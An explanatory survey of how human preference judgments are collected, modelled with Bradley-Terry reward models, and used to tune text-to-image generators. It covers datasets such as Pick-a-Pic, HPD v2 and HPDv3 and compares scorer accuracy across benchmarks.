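# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in image generation: learning aesthetic preferences and how they change the images

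## How text-to-image systems work and where human judgment enters

A text-to-image model, or generator, such as DALL·E, Midjourney or Stable Diffusion, produces an image from a written prompt. Such models first learn from very large collections of captioned images. Developers then often tune them on human judgments of which pictures look better or fit their prompts better. This tuning is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though the name is used for several different procedures. In the textbook form, people compare or rate outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and developers then train the generator to produce images with high predicted scores.

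Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*, trace reinforcement learning from human feedback to research in which models learned a reward from human comparisons instead of having one written by hand. The method's best-known early success was OpenAI's InstructGPT. After this training, the 1.3-billion-parameter language model followed instructions better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

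### From noise to picture

*Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes several families of image generation model in rough chronological order, from variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks to diffusion models and then flow matching. The last two work in much the same way, by starting from random noise and removing it in steps.

Take the prompt "a red bicycle leaning against a stone wall". During training the model never has to draw this from nothing. The training program takes a captioned photograph and mixes it with random noise. In the flow-matching recipe of Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, the mixture is

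xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

where x₀ is the clean image, ε is pure noise, and t runs from 0 (all image) to 1 (all noise). The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption. It must predict ε − x₀, the direction that leads from the image to the noise, and the training loss is the squared error of that prediction. Older diffusion models mix in the noise along a different path and usually predict the noise itself. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, write both kinds of training as one loss with different weights on the noise levels.

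To generate a new picture, the program fills a canvas with random numbers and sets t to 1. It computes the predicted direction, moves the canvas a short way against it, and repeats until t reaches 0. The first steps can settle only the coarse layout. Pure noise carries no information about any particular picture, so the best the program can do is move towards an average of the images that would suit the prompt. Once a dark shape has formed where the bicycle will stand, fewer images fit the canvas and the predictions become more specific. The number of steps varies. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a full generator that uses 40 steps and a compressed version that uses only 4, with comparable results in the side-by-side examples it prints.

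Most of this work happens on a compressed form of the image. Qwen-Image-2.0 shrinks each side sixteenfold, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with 64 numbers in each, which is about a twelfth of the original data. A decoder then expands the finished grid into pixels.

The prompt reaches the generator through a text encoder, a separate network that turns words into lists of numbers. Developers usually train the encoder beforehand and keep it unchanged while training the generator. At every step, the generator's layers combine these numbers with the unfinished image. This is how the word "red" affects the color of the bicycle, though it sometimes affects the wall too.

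A prompt that specifies a bicycle, a colour and a wall still leaves open the season, the camera angle, and whether the image is a photograph or a woodcut. The starting noise determines these details. With a deterministic sampler, the same noise and prompt produce the same image, and new noise produces a different one. A generator therefore defines a probability distribution over images for each prompt, and training on human preferences changes that distribution.

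The training loss measures how well the network removes the noise, not beauty, so a generator trained only on this loss reproduces the range of its training pictures, including the dull ones. Xu and colleagues say they trained further because the loss does not directly capture composition, texture or coherence of style.

### Classifier-free guidance

Most diffusion systems add a correction at generation time that makes the image follow the prompt more closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced it. During training the program occasionally deletes the caption (one time in ten for Qwen-Image-2.0), so the same network learns to remove noise both with a prompt and without one. At generation time it makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

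guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with prompt − w × prediction without prompt

When w is zero, the formula returns the ordinary prediction. Larger values push the image away from what pictures generally look like and towards the features that distinguish a red bicycle against a stone wall.

Stronger guidance makes the images less varied. Ho and Salimans tested guidance on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by the object they show, using two standard measures. The Inception Score rises when an image classifier recognises the generated objects with confidence. FID compares the statistics of the generated images with those of real photographs, and it rises (gets worse) when the generated set is too uniform. On small images, raising w from 0.1 to 4 lifted the Inception Score from 66 to 260 and worsened FID from 1.55 to 26.22, as individual images became clearer but more alike.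 The strongly guided samples also had saturated colours. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) reports the same loss of variety on a toy distribution, where guided samples gather in the centre of the data.

None of this involves human preferences. People often complain that images from preference-trained generators are too vivid and too alike, but attributing these traits to preference training requires first ruling out guidance as the cause.

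### CLIP: images and texts in one space

Almost every later stage also uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image and a text match. Radford, Kim and colleagues built it at OpenAI and described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers of the same length. These lists act as positions in a shared space, where a photograph of a cat and the words "a photo of a cat" are close together (*Generative Models*, 2026).

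Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step compared every image in a batch of 32,768 pairs with every caption in the batch, including more than a billion wrong pairings. Training adjusted the encoders to bring each image close to its own caption and push it away from the others. Closeness means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers that the encoders produce for an image and a caption.

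Learning to match images with captions teaches CLIP about content and a fair amount about style, since captions mention both. This training doesn't test whether people like an image, so a plain snapshot of a bicycle can match its caption as well as a prize-winning photograph matches its own. Developers who want to predict what people like still often start with CLIP, because it can already recognize what an image shows, and train it further on human ratings or choices.

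### Where people's judgments come in

Human judgment can affect a generator through the choice of its training images. Qwen-Image-2.0's data pipeline starts with eight filters, including one that uses CLIP to remove images whose captions do not match, and adds an aesthetic filter when training moves up to 1,024-pixel images. *Lens* (2026), a report on another text-to-image model, describes a nine-step cleaning procedure that leaves about 800 million images. One step discards every image that scores below 3 on Aesthetic Predictor v2.5, a program that estimates how attractive people would find a picture. The best-known program of this kind is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. A minimum score determines which images the generator can learn from, and the people whose ratings the score is based on may not have known that their ratings would be used to select training data.

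Developers also choose training images by hand. The Qwen Team trained its generator for 700,000 steps at low resolution and 250,000 more at rising resolution, then finished with about 10,000 steps of supervised tuning on images that had passed stricter filters and manual curation. This last stage kept the same loss function and changed only the images. The generator learns the curators' taste by imitating the images they chose, and it gets no information about which ones they rejected.

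Training against a reward model also uses the rejected images. For each prompt, the generator of Xu and colleagues produces a group of images, and the reward models score every one. The update then makes images like the above-average ones more likely and images like the rest less likely. Their system has separate reward models for fit to the prompt, general aesthetics and portraits, all of them vision-language models that score images from 1 to 5. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) gives the usual training objective as the average reward minus a KL penalty, which grows as the generator's output distribution moves away from that of the base model (the generator before this round of training). After the whole procedure, Qwen-Image-2.0 scored 1193 on a public leaderboard, 78 points above its base model. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as chess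 does, and on the usual Elo scale a 78-point lead means winning about 61% of head-to-head comparisons.

Feedback can also train a model that rewrites prompts before they reach the generator. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a language model to fill in missing detail, so a prompt for a bicycle might gain evening light and a mossy wall that the user never mentioned. The Qwen Team trained this rewriter by reinforcement learning on scores for the finished images, without changing the generator. The scores for appearance came from another AI model rather than directly from people.

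A reward model can steer the output even when no weights change. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of doing this. Best-of-N selection generates several images, such as twenty pictures of a bicycle, and keeps the one with the highest score. Noise optimisation works on a single picture. One such method, ReNO, calculates how the score would change with each number in the starting noise, shifts the noise in the direction that raises the score, generates the picture again, and repeats. These methods take extra computing time for every image.

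Votes on public leaderboards are now used to train image generators as well as to rank them. On Arena, also called LMArena, users vote between images that different generators have made from the same prompt, without knowing which generator made which. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a reward model on about 5 million Arena votes over images from more than 100 generators. They combined it with automatic checks on prompt fit and used the result to tune two existing generators. FLUX.2-dev rose 69 points on the Arena leaderboard. Ideogram-4 rose only from 1204 to 1224, with a margin of 13 points on the second figure. All six researchers are affiliated with Arena Intelligence, the company behind the leaderboard. The FLUX.2-dev result is good evidence that a generator can learn to please Arena's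 voters, but it doesn't show whether other people would see the same improvement, because Arena votes were used both to train the reward model and to measure the gain.

### Which of these are reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates outputs, each output receives a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. The reward can come from any source, but strictly speaking, the method is RLHF only when the reward represents human judgments. In image generation, that reward is nearly always a reward model's prediction of those judgments, because people could not score millions of images during training. Much of what is called RLHF does not meet this strict definition.

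| Use of human judgment | What changes | Strictly reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training images | The training set | No |
| Tuning on hand-picked images | The generator's weights | No, it is imitation |
| Sampling images, scoring them and reinforcing the better ones | The generator's weights | Yes |
| Following the reward model's gradient back into the generator | The generator's weights | No |
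| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) on stored pairs | The generator's weights | No |
| Training a prompt rewriter on image scores | The rewriter's weights | Yes, but the generator stays the same |
| Best-of-N selection, noise optimisation | The choice of image or of noise | No |
| Leaderboard votes | Nothing, until someone trains on them | No |

The fourth and fifth rows cause most of the confusion. A reward model is itself a neural network, so a developer can calculate directly how each of the generator's weights affects the score and adjust the weights to raise it, without trial and error. Liang and colleagues say that such methods are not reinforcement learning "in the strict sense". DPO also does without a separate reward model. It takes pairs of images in which people preferred one to the other and raises the generator's probability of producing the preferred image relative to the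 rejected one. Liang and colleagues point out that DPO bypasses exploration, yet their survey counts it as a reinforcement learning method. Their table also lists ReNO under DPO, although ReNO changes no weights. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, more accurately class ReNO as alignment at generation time. "Preference training" is a safer name for all methods that change a generator's weights so that its images score higher on a reward model or win more human comparisons.

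Ma and colleagues observe that picking the best of several samples helps only if the generator already produces good ones often enough. If one bicycle in ten thousand has the look that people want, a batch of twenty will almost never contain it. Reinforcement learning can make that look common by gradually adjusting the generator's weights. This also makes it riskier than picking from samples, because it will just as readily make common anything the reward model scores highly by mistake.

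All of this assumes that people's choices between pictures contain something that a model can learn and that can fairly be called taste. This raises the questions of whether that assumption holds and how images change when a generator is trained on what the model learned.

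## What people record when they rate or choose images

When someone clicks on one of two pictures, the record shows only which one they chose. They may have liked its colours, or it may have been the only one that showed the bicycle they had asked for. They may also have found the other picture disturbing or noticed a six-fingered hand in it. Reward models learn from very large numbers of these records, and what they learn depends on why people made those choices.

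### Four judgments in one click

Aesthetic preference is how much a person likes the way an image looks. Technical fidelity is freedom from errors such as malformed limbs, smeared detail or accidentally repeated objects. Prompt relevance is how well the image shows what the prompt describes. Harmlessness is the absence of content that would hurt or distress people.

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate some of the qualities people judge in an image. Annotators rated each image from 1 to 7 for prompt relevance ("alignment"), fidelity and overall quality, and ticked boxes for problems such as violent content. There was no separate scale for how much they liked an image, but liking still affected the fidelity score, because a 7 required the picture to be "beautiful and coordinated" as well as free of errors.

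In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) told annotators of their dataset, HPD v2, to put an image's appeal and fidelity above its relevance to the prompt. Relevance decided the order only when two images were about equally appealing. For the prompt "a cat with two horns on its head", annotators had to rank a well-made cat with elf ears instead of horns above a blurred and badly misshapen image. Xu, Liu and colleagues gave a similar instruction, with an exception for an image that matched the prompt clearly better and was only slightly worse otherwise. So in both datasets, a beautiful image that ignores the prompt can win because of the researchers' instructions, and a reward model trained on the rankings cannot distinguish the effect of those instructions from the annotators' own taste.

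Under the HPD v2 guidance, a severely blurred image ranked below a clean one even if the blurred one fitted the prompt better. There was no exception for blur that the user wanted, as in a prompt for a cyclist blurred by motion. Such prompts were probably rare in the data, because Wu, Hao and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the user prompts before generating any images, with instructions to remove modifiers such as sharpness, light, image quality and artists' names. One user's request for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting in the manner of two named artists became a request for a regal depiction of Isis. The team rewrote the prompts because many contained contradictory style words, and 28.5% included "artstation", which means little to a generator whose training captions lacked the word. But the rewriting also removed many of the cases in which following the prompt requires an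 unusual look.

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, built a successor dataset, HPDv3, and trained a reward model on it. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, gave this model a prompt for a very noisy picture with poor lighting. The image that matched the prompt scored 0.17, while an image made from the original, ordinary caption scored 11.56.

The standard for prompt relevance depends on how much freedom the prompt leaves, and Ban and colleagues sorted 10,000 prompts from Arena users on that basis. A request for a pixel-art spaceship "with no background" is strict, so anything extra is a mistake, whereas "Cat in red moccasins" is open enough that an added garden might be welcome. Their classifier labelled 3,140 prompts strict and 2,405 open, with most of the rest in between.

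When a prompt asks for horror, the criteria of harmlessness and relevance conflict. Xu, Liu and colleagues gave annotators a box to tick for images that caused psychological discomfort, and told them to rank a less toxic image above a more relevant one. If the prompt asks for a monster in a dark cave, annotators are most likely to tick the box for the image that fits the prompt best. Other teams removed much of this material before anyone judged it. Wu, Hao and colleagues screened prompts for unsafe content, and Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, blocked listed phrases and banned users who generated unsafe images.

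### The main collections

| Collection | Who judged | Instruction | Judgments | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 6,394 users of a public web app | "Click the image you personally prefer" | 968,965 when the 2023 paper appeared | Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL variants, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 |
| ImageRewardDB | Annotators from a labelling company | Rate relevance, fidelity and overall quality, flag harm, then rank | 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts | Stable Diffusion, 4 to 9 images per prompt |
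| HPD v2 | 57 contractors, including 7 checkers | Rank by universal and personal appeal, with looks ahead of the prompt | 798,090 pairs | Nine generators and everyday photographs |
| HPDv3 | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users | Choose the preferred image, weighing detail, artistry, aesthetics and fit | 1.17 million pairs | 16 generators, selected photographs, Midjourney images |
| Arena votes | Visitors to the leaderboard site | Pick the preferred image | About 5 million pairs | More than 100 generators |

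The wording of the instruction affects how people rank images. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) found in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* that attractive faces gained more when people ranked by aesthetic preference than when they ranked by image quality.

Pick-a-Pic is the research dataset closest to ordinary use. Kirstain and colleagues recruited users through social media and let them write their own prompts in an app. The app showed two images, the user picked one or declared a tie, and a new image replaced the loser. This continued until the user changed the prompt, so a picture that kept winning appeared in many comparisons. The app also recorded an anonymous identifier for each user, so researchers can group one person's choices, as *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) did. Wu, Hao and colleagues recorded no such identifier for HPD v2.

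Pick-a-Pic users also chose the image that came closer to the idea they had in mind, which was often fuller than the prompt they typed. Their choices can therefore reflect how well an image matches intentions they left out of the prompt, as well as how well it matches the prompt itself.

Collecting comparisons through a web app also skewed Pick-a-Pic toward a small set of prompts. Wu, Hao and colleagues found that prompts occurring more than 50 times made up 4.7% of the distinct prompts but 34.9% of the comparisons. Kirstain and colleagues gave repeated prompts less weight when they trained their reward model. The published data are smaller than the running total. The first version had 583,747 training pairs, and *FestDPO* (2026) reports 851,293 pairs in the second.

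Paid collections give researchers more control over who judges. In ImageRewardDB, 95.8% of the annotators had at least a college-level education, and the team rejected applicants who agreed too little with the researchers and with other annotators. Wu, Hao and colleagues were more lenient, accepting 61% of applicants. They would hire someone whose rankings differed from the checkers' if that person could explain the rankings. They describe their annotators as average people without training in art appreciation, though one table in their paper lists them as experts.

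The choice of images limits the preferences annotators can express. Xu, Liu and colleagues found a body problem, such as a malformed limb, in about 21% of their images. Annotators could have decided many of those comparisons by the visible defect rather than by taste. For HPDv3, Ma, Shui and colleagues wanted excellent photographs to mark the upper end of quality. They collected about 5 million and, before annotators saw any pairs, used an aesthetic predictor to select the 57,759 that would count as excellent. They trained their own predictor on 20,000 annotated images because the open-source one strongly favoured oil paintings.

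The Arena votes run from 16 April 2025 to 7 June 2026 and cover much newer generators. Voters write their own prompts, as in Pick-a-Pic. Ban and colleagues removed careless voters and poor prompts before training on the votes, but still found that the votes carried little information about some kinds of prompt relevance, such as whether every requested object was present. Voters comparing two attractive images may not check for each object.

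### Choosing, ranking and rating

A pairwise choice is quick and doesn't require raters to share a scale, but it doesn't record how strong the preference is or whether both images were bad. If people must choose when they have no preference, their random votes are recorded as real preferences. Kirstain and colleagues tried showing four images without allowing ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. The last design kept users more engaged and produced the best agreement between raters.

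Ranking produces more pairs for the same effort. An annotator who puts four images in order supplies six pairs, and one who orders nine supplies 36, so the number of pairs overstates how many separate judgments people made. The training part of HPD v2 has 645,090 comparisons, but they come from 107,515 groups of four images, each ranked by a single annotator. With the test set included, the dataset's 798,090 comparisons come from about 111,500 rankings. The pairs in a ranking all reflect one person's mood and attention at the time. They also have to be consistent with each other, whereas in separate comparisons someone might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for a different reason each time.

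The rating form can add or remove preferences. In ImageRewardDB, annotators ranked images by dragging them into five slots that held at most two each. An annotator with nine images therefore had to declare at least four ties, even if they considered no two images equal. The software also rejected rankings that contradicted the annotator's earlier scores, so the definitions behind those scores carried over into the ranking.

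Numerical ratings record how good each image is and how far apart two images are, which the other two formats lose. An annotator can give both images a 2, or one a 2 and the other a 7. The best-known aesthetic predictor learned from ratings of this kind, in the AVA and Simulacra collections. But one person's 5 may be another's 6, and we can't tell from the numbers whether the two people disagree about the picture or about the scale. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) gives some idea of how much agreement is lost this way. Three annotators compared sets of generated images on a graded scale, and the study measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.57, 0.58 and 0.33 on the three groups of prompts. When the researchers merged the grades and kept only which set was preferred, it was 0.56, 0.62 and 0.41, so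 in two of the three groups some of the disagreement was about how much better one set was.

### How far people agree

Agreement between annotators limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. Suppose 80% of people prefer the left image of a pair. Two people chosen at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while the best possible prediction, "left", will match a random person 80% of the time. In general, if a share p prefers the left image, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the best prediction is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger.

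In ImageRewardDB, two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers agreed with one another on 71.2%. The annotators' disagreement limits how well a model can predict individual choices if it doesn't know whose choice it is predicting. If every pair split people in the same proportion, the best possible model could match about 78% of choices. If people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it could match only 65.3%. The true limit is somewhere between the two. Xu, Liu and colleagues also report that a single annotator matched the majority only 53.9% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the 65.3%, since a majority should be easier to match than another annotator chosen at random.

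Agreement between annotators was higher in HPD v2, at 78.1%, and a single annotator matched the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time. Agreement depended heavily on which generators the annotators were comparing, so the higher figure doesn't mean that they were more careful. Agreement reached 93.1% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against GLIDE, a much weaker model, and fell to 61.6% for two weak models, FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP. Between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 it was 65.2%, almost exactly the figure for ImageRewardDB, which consists of Stable Diffusion images. People agree much more about large differences in quality than about small ones. Agreement should therefore fall as the leading generators become equally competent, because the choice between them is increasingly a matter of taste.

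Pick-a-Pic has no directly comparable figure. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to guess users' choices, and the guessers scored 68.0%. Random guessing scored 56.8%, because a guess earned half a point when either it or the user's answer was a tie. The guessers fell short of 100% partly because people ordinarily disagree about images and partly because the guessers didn't know what the user had in mind.

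Ma, Shui and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPD v2. Wu, Hao and colleagues give 78.1% for HPD v2, so the two teams were measuring different things, and HPDv3's 76.5% can't be compared with the other agreement rates. In the Arena, each voter writes a prompt and judges the images made for it, so agreement can't be measured unless a second person judges the same pair.

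### What filtering removes

The HPDv3 dataset deals with disagreement by screening both annotators and image pairs. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs, with 80% convergence among them. Applicants then had to match the reference answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. After the main dataset was annotated, only pairs with a confidence above 95% went into the training data. Confidence differs from the share of votes, since a pair on which eight of nine annotators agreed (88.9%) had a confidence of 0.98. Elsewhere the paper gives the threshold as 90% agreement.

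There is a good case for screening raters and their votes. One of the two sample records in the paper includes a response made in less than a second, hardly long enough to look at both images, and wrong labels train a reward model to favour the wrong features. If a pair is kept only when at least eight of nine votes agree, a pair on which people choose at random will pass only about 4% of the time. The entry test also screens out people who guess, since they would pass only about six times in a thousand.

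Guo and colleagues object that unconventional preferences would show up as disagreement. They also note that 88.95% of the annotators were between 18 and 40. Ma, Shui and colleagues present this as an advantage, because people of that age know current fashion trends. Such a sample may suit a company selling to the same age group, but it is a weak basis for a general measure of human preference.

The arithmetic supports part of the objection. If 70% of people prefer one image in a pair and 30% prefer the other, at least eight of nine annotators will agree only about 20% of the time, so requiring this agreement would discard about four in five such pairs. Nearly all the remaining pairs would be labeled with the majority's choice. With one annotator per pair, as in the training part of HPD v2, about 30% of the labels on such pairs would go to the minority's choice, and a model could learn that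 the majority's lead was modest. The entry test similarly filters people, since an applicant who sincerely agrees with the artists on 70% of pairs would fail it about three times in four.

The filter covered only part of HPSv3's training data, although Guo and colleagues write as if it covered all of it. Of the 1.52 million training pairs, about 620,000 (41%) came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageRewardDB and Midjourney users, without the 95% rule. Another 250,000 came from HPD v2, filtered instead by a model that Ma, Shui and colleagues had trained on hand-picked examples. Some minority choices must have remained in the unfiltered pairs.

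It is unknown how much real taste the filter removed. Guo and colleagues base their argument on the procedure rather than on an examination of the rejected pairs, and Wu, Hao and colleagues concede in their documentation that noise and differences in taste are usually hard to distinguish. Showing the same people the same pairs a few weeks later would help tell them apart, because careless choices should often change and real preferences should mostly stay the same.

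## How a model learns to predict those choices, and how well

A reward model gives each image a number, but annotators in the large comparison datasets mostly recorded only which image they preferred. The training program has to infer the scores from those choices. Almost every reward model is trained to do this with a formula from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on the method of paired comparisons.

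### From choices to scores

Suppose each image has a positive strength s, and an image's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

An image of strength 3 then beats an image of strength 1 three times in four. A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so the model writes each strength as eʳ, where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by the strength of A gives

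P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings follow the same curve in other units, with a gap of 1 equal to about 174 Elo points.

The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two images' scores, so adding 5 to the score of every bicycle picture changes none of the predictions about bicycles. Because both images in a training pair share a prompt, the data also don't show whether a bicycle picture that scores 8 is better than a cathedral picture that scores 7.

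The training loss for one choice is

loss = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

Suppose two bicycle pictures score 2 and 1. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first and 1.31 if they chose the second. Each choice pushes the gap between the scores in favour of the chosen picture, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave the other picture (0.27 in the first case, 0.73 in the second). If 70% of people choose the first picture, the pushes balance when σ(gap) = 0.7, a gap of 0.85.

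If half the public loves a woodcut of a bicycle and dislikes a photograph of the same bicycle, and the other half feels the reverse, the votes split evenly and the gap between the two images' scores settles at zero. The same happens with two near-identical photographs that nobody cares about, because people click at random. In the loss that Kirstain and colleagues used for Pick-a-Pic, a tie counts as half a vote for each image, so two users who chose opposite images affect the gap exactly as two users who declared a tie do. The gap therefore doesn't distinguish strong, opposing preferences from indifference.

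Ma, Shui and colleagues modified the formula for HPSv3. Their model represents each image's score as a bell curve, with a predicted mean and spread, and averages the probability of winning over both images' curves. A wide spread pulls the prediction towards 50%, so a mistaken label has less effect on training. This raised accuracy by 0.6 points on HPDv3 and 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic. A wide spread can result from either careless annotation or real differences in taste, and the model doesn't distinguish between them.

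### What the scorers are built from

Kirstain and colleagues made PickScore by fine-tuning CLIP on Pick-a-Pic. PickScore multiplies the text vector by the image vector as CLIP does, but they trained it so that the product predicts users' choices instead of captions. The training took less than an hour on eight GPUs. HPSv2, by Wu, Hao and colleagues, starts from the same kind of CLIP model and retrains the last 20 layers of the image encoder and the last 11 of the text encoder on HPD v2.

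Both scorers combine text and image only at the end, in a single multiplication. Xu, Liu and colleagues instead built ImageReward on BLIP, another image-text model, and combined text and image features through cross-attention, which lets the network relate individual words to individual parts of the picture. A small network then turns the result into a score. Trained on the same data, this version predicted 65.1% of choices correctly, compared with 63.0% for a CLIP version. Raising the number of training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000 added about two percentage points. The model overfitted quickly, so the team froze some of its layers.

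MPS, from *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), returns four scores from one network: aesthetics, fit to the prompt, amount of detail, and overall preference. For each score, a mask keeps only the prompt words that are relevant to it. The training data contain 918,315 choices across the four scores.

HPSv3 replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that can already answer questions about pictures. A small network converts the model's internal features into the score. Size seems to have mattered more than the switch from CLIP to Qwen2-VL. Trained on the same data, a CLIP scorer reached 63.5% on HPDv3, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL reached 66.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter version reached 76.9%. The reward model that Ban and colleagues trained on Arena votes has the same basic design but 27 billion parameters. *DiT-Reward*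 (2026) instead takes its features from an image generator, to test whether the generator also encodes what people prefer.

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) drops the separate scoring network. It shows a vision-language model the prompt, two images and written criteria, and asks whether one image is better than the other. The reward is the probability that the model's next word is "yes". During training, the comparison image is one of the best from a batch that the generator made earlier, so each new image is judged against a strong one. The example criteria concern objects, lettering, requested style and setting, and the paper leaves "aesthetic generation" to future work. RewardDance therefore mostly predicts how well an image matches its prompt, and its accuracy is little evidence of how well it predicts aesthetic preferences.

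VisionReward breaks preference into named parts. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, wrote 61 yes/no questions about images, grouped into 18 sub-dimensions, and trained a vision-language model on annotators' answers. The reward is a weighted sum:

R = Σ wᵢ × (1 if the answer to question i is yes, otherwise 0)

Logistic regression on 44,000 human choices sets the weights, which makes this a Bradley-Terry model. Anyone can see how much each answer contributes to the score, and a developer can object to a weight. Annotators gave the same answer 89% of the time, far above the 65% to 78% agreement on which image is better. Part of the difference may arise because some questions have the same answer for most images, since the team had to rebalance the yes and no answers before training.

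### How often they are right

A scorer's accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which it ranks the image people chose above the other. Random guessing scores 50%, or 56.8% on Pick-a-Pic because that dataset includes ties.

In 2023, PickScore reached 70.5% accuracy on Pick-a-Pic, against 68.0% for the human guessers, and Kirstain and colleagues called this superhuman. But the guessers had not written the prompts. The test also had only 500 pairs, which gives a sampling error of about two points, so the 2.5-point lead could be luck. ImageReward's accuracy that year was 65.1%, almost equal to the 65.3% agreement between annotators. HPSv2 scored 83.3% on HPD v2, above the 78.1% rate at which two annotators agreed but below the 85.0% rate at which one annotator agreed with the averaged ranking. A scorer can beat one person at predicting another's choices because it learns the average of many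 people's votes. HPSv2's score is also somewhat inflated because Wu, Hao and colleagues chose its training settings by accuracy on the test set.

*HPSv3++* (2026) now has the best score on HPDv3, at 86.7%, ten points above HPSv3. It also scores 76.3% on GenAI-Bench, although *RubricRM* (2026) reports that some pairs in that benchmark have mismatched images or wrong labels. On MM-RewardBench2, a newer benchmark with 1,000 text-to-image pairs, general-purpose models do better than most trained scorers. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.1% when asked directly which image was better and 78.9% with the paper's method of supplying explicit criteria, while HPSv3 scored 60.2%. *RationalRewards* (2026) narrows this gap with an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons before it judges. The model beats the open scorers that output only a number and comes close to GPT-5.

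| Scorer | MM-RewardBench2 | HPDv3 | HPD v2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageRewardDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 51.0 | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
| Aesthetic predictor (ignores the prompt) | – | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 54.0 | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 58.6 | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 54.7 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| MPS | – | 64.3 | 83.5 | 63.1 | 67.5 |
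| VisionReward | – | – | 81.7 | – | – |
| HPSv3 | 60.2 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| HPSv3++ | – | 86.7 | – | 70.5 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5, asked directly | 70.5 | 72.4 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked directly | 75.1 | 76.6 | – | – | – |
| One person predicting another | – | – | 78.1 | 68.0 | 65.3 |

The table omits RewardDance because Wu, Gao and colleagues used their own test sets. Their largest model, with 26 billion parameters, scored 78.4% on pairs held out from their own data and 80.9% on pairs from public collections, including ImageReward's. The 1-billion-parameter version scored 64.7% and 69.1%.

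Training HPSv3++ on 191,466 new human comparisons left its accuracy on HPDv3 at 76.5%. Its gain over HPSv3 came afterwards, when the team added a small network that estimates from the image how capable its generator is and feeds this estimate into the score. HPDv3 mostly compares images from different generators, so a scorer that recognises the better generator can often pick the winner without judging the image, which may explain part of the gain. On aesthetic comparisons between images from a single generator, adding the network raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 79.1%.

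### The argument that taste is learnable

Developers who train a generator on such a score are relying on four claims, usually without stating them:

1. People agree enough about images for there to be something to learn.
2. The image and the prompt contain the features that people agree about.
3. A scorer that learned from some generators and prompts also works on new ones.
4. A scorer that predicts choices well is safe to maximise.

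### Do people agree enough?

These scorers predict held-out votes better than chance, which would be impossible if people's choices were pure noise. HPSv2 predicts HPD v2 choices more accurately than one annotator predicts another's, so the votes must have a shared component that remains after averaging.

The preferences people share may be much narrower than taste. The HPD v2 annotators agreed most when one generator was far worse than the other, so high accuracy on a mixed test set can come mostly from pairs in which one image is a failure. Instructions and filters also increase agreement, an objection Guo and colleagues raise about HPDv3.

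Xu, Huang and colleagues tested scorers on 500 harder pairs, in which Stable Diffusion XL made both images. With ties removed, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and MPS were between 50.7% and 57.6% accurate, and VisionReward was 59.5% accurate. All five had scored at least 74% on HPD v2. Either people disagree about images of similar quality or the scorers miss what people agree about, and accuracy alone can't show which.

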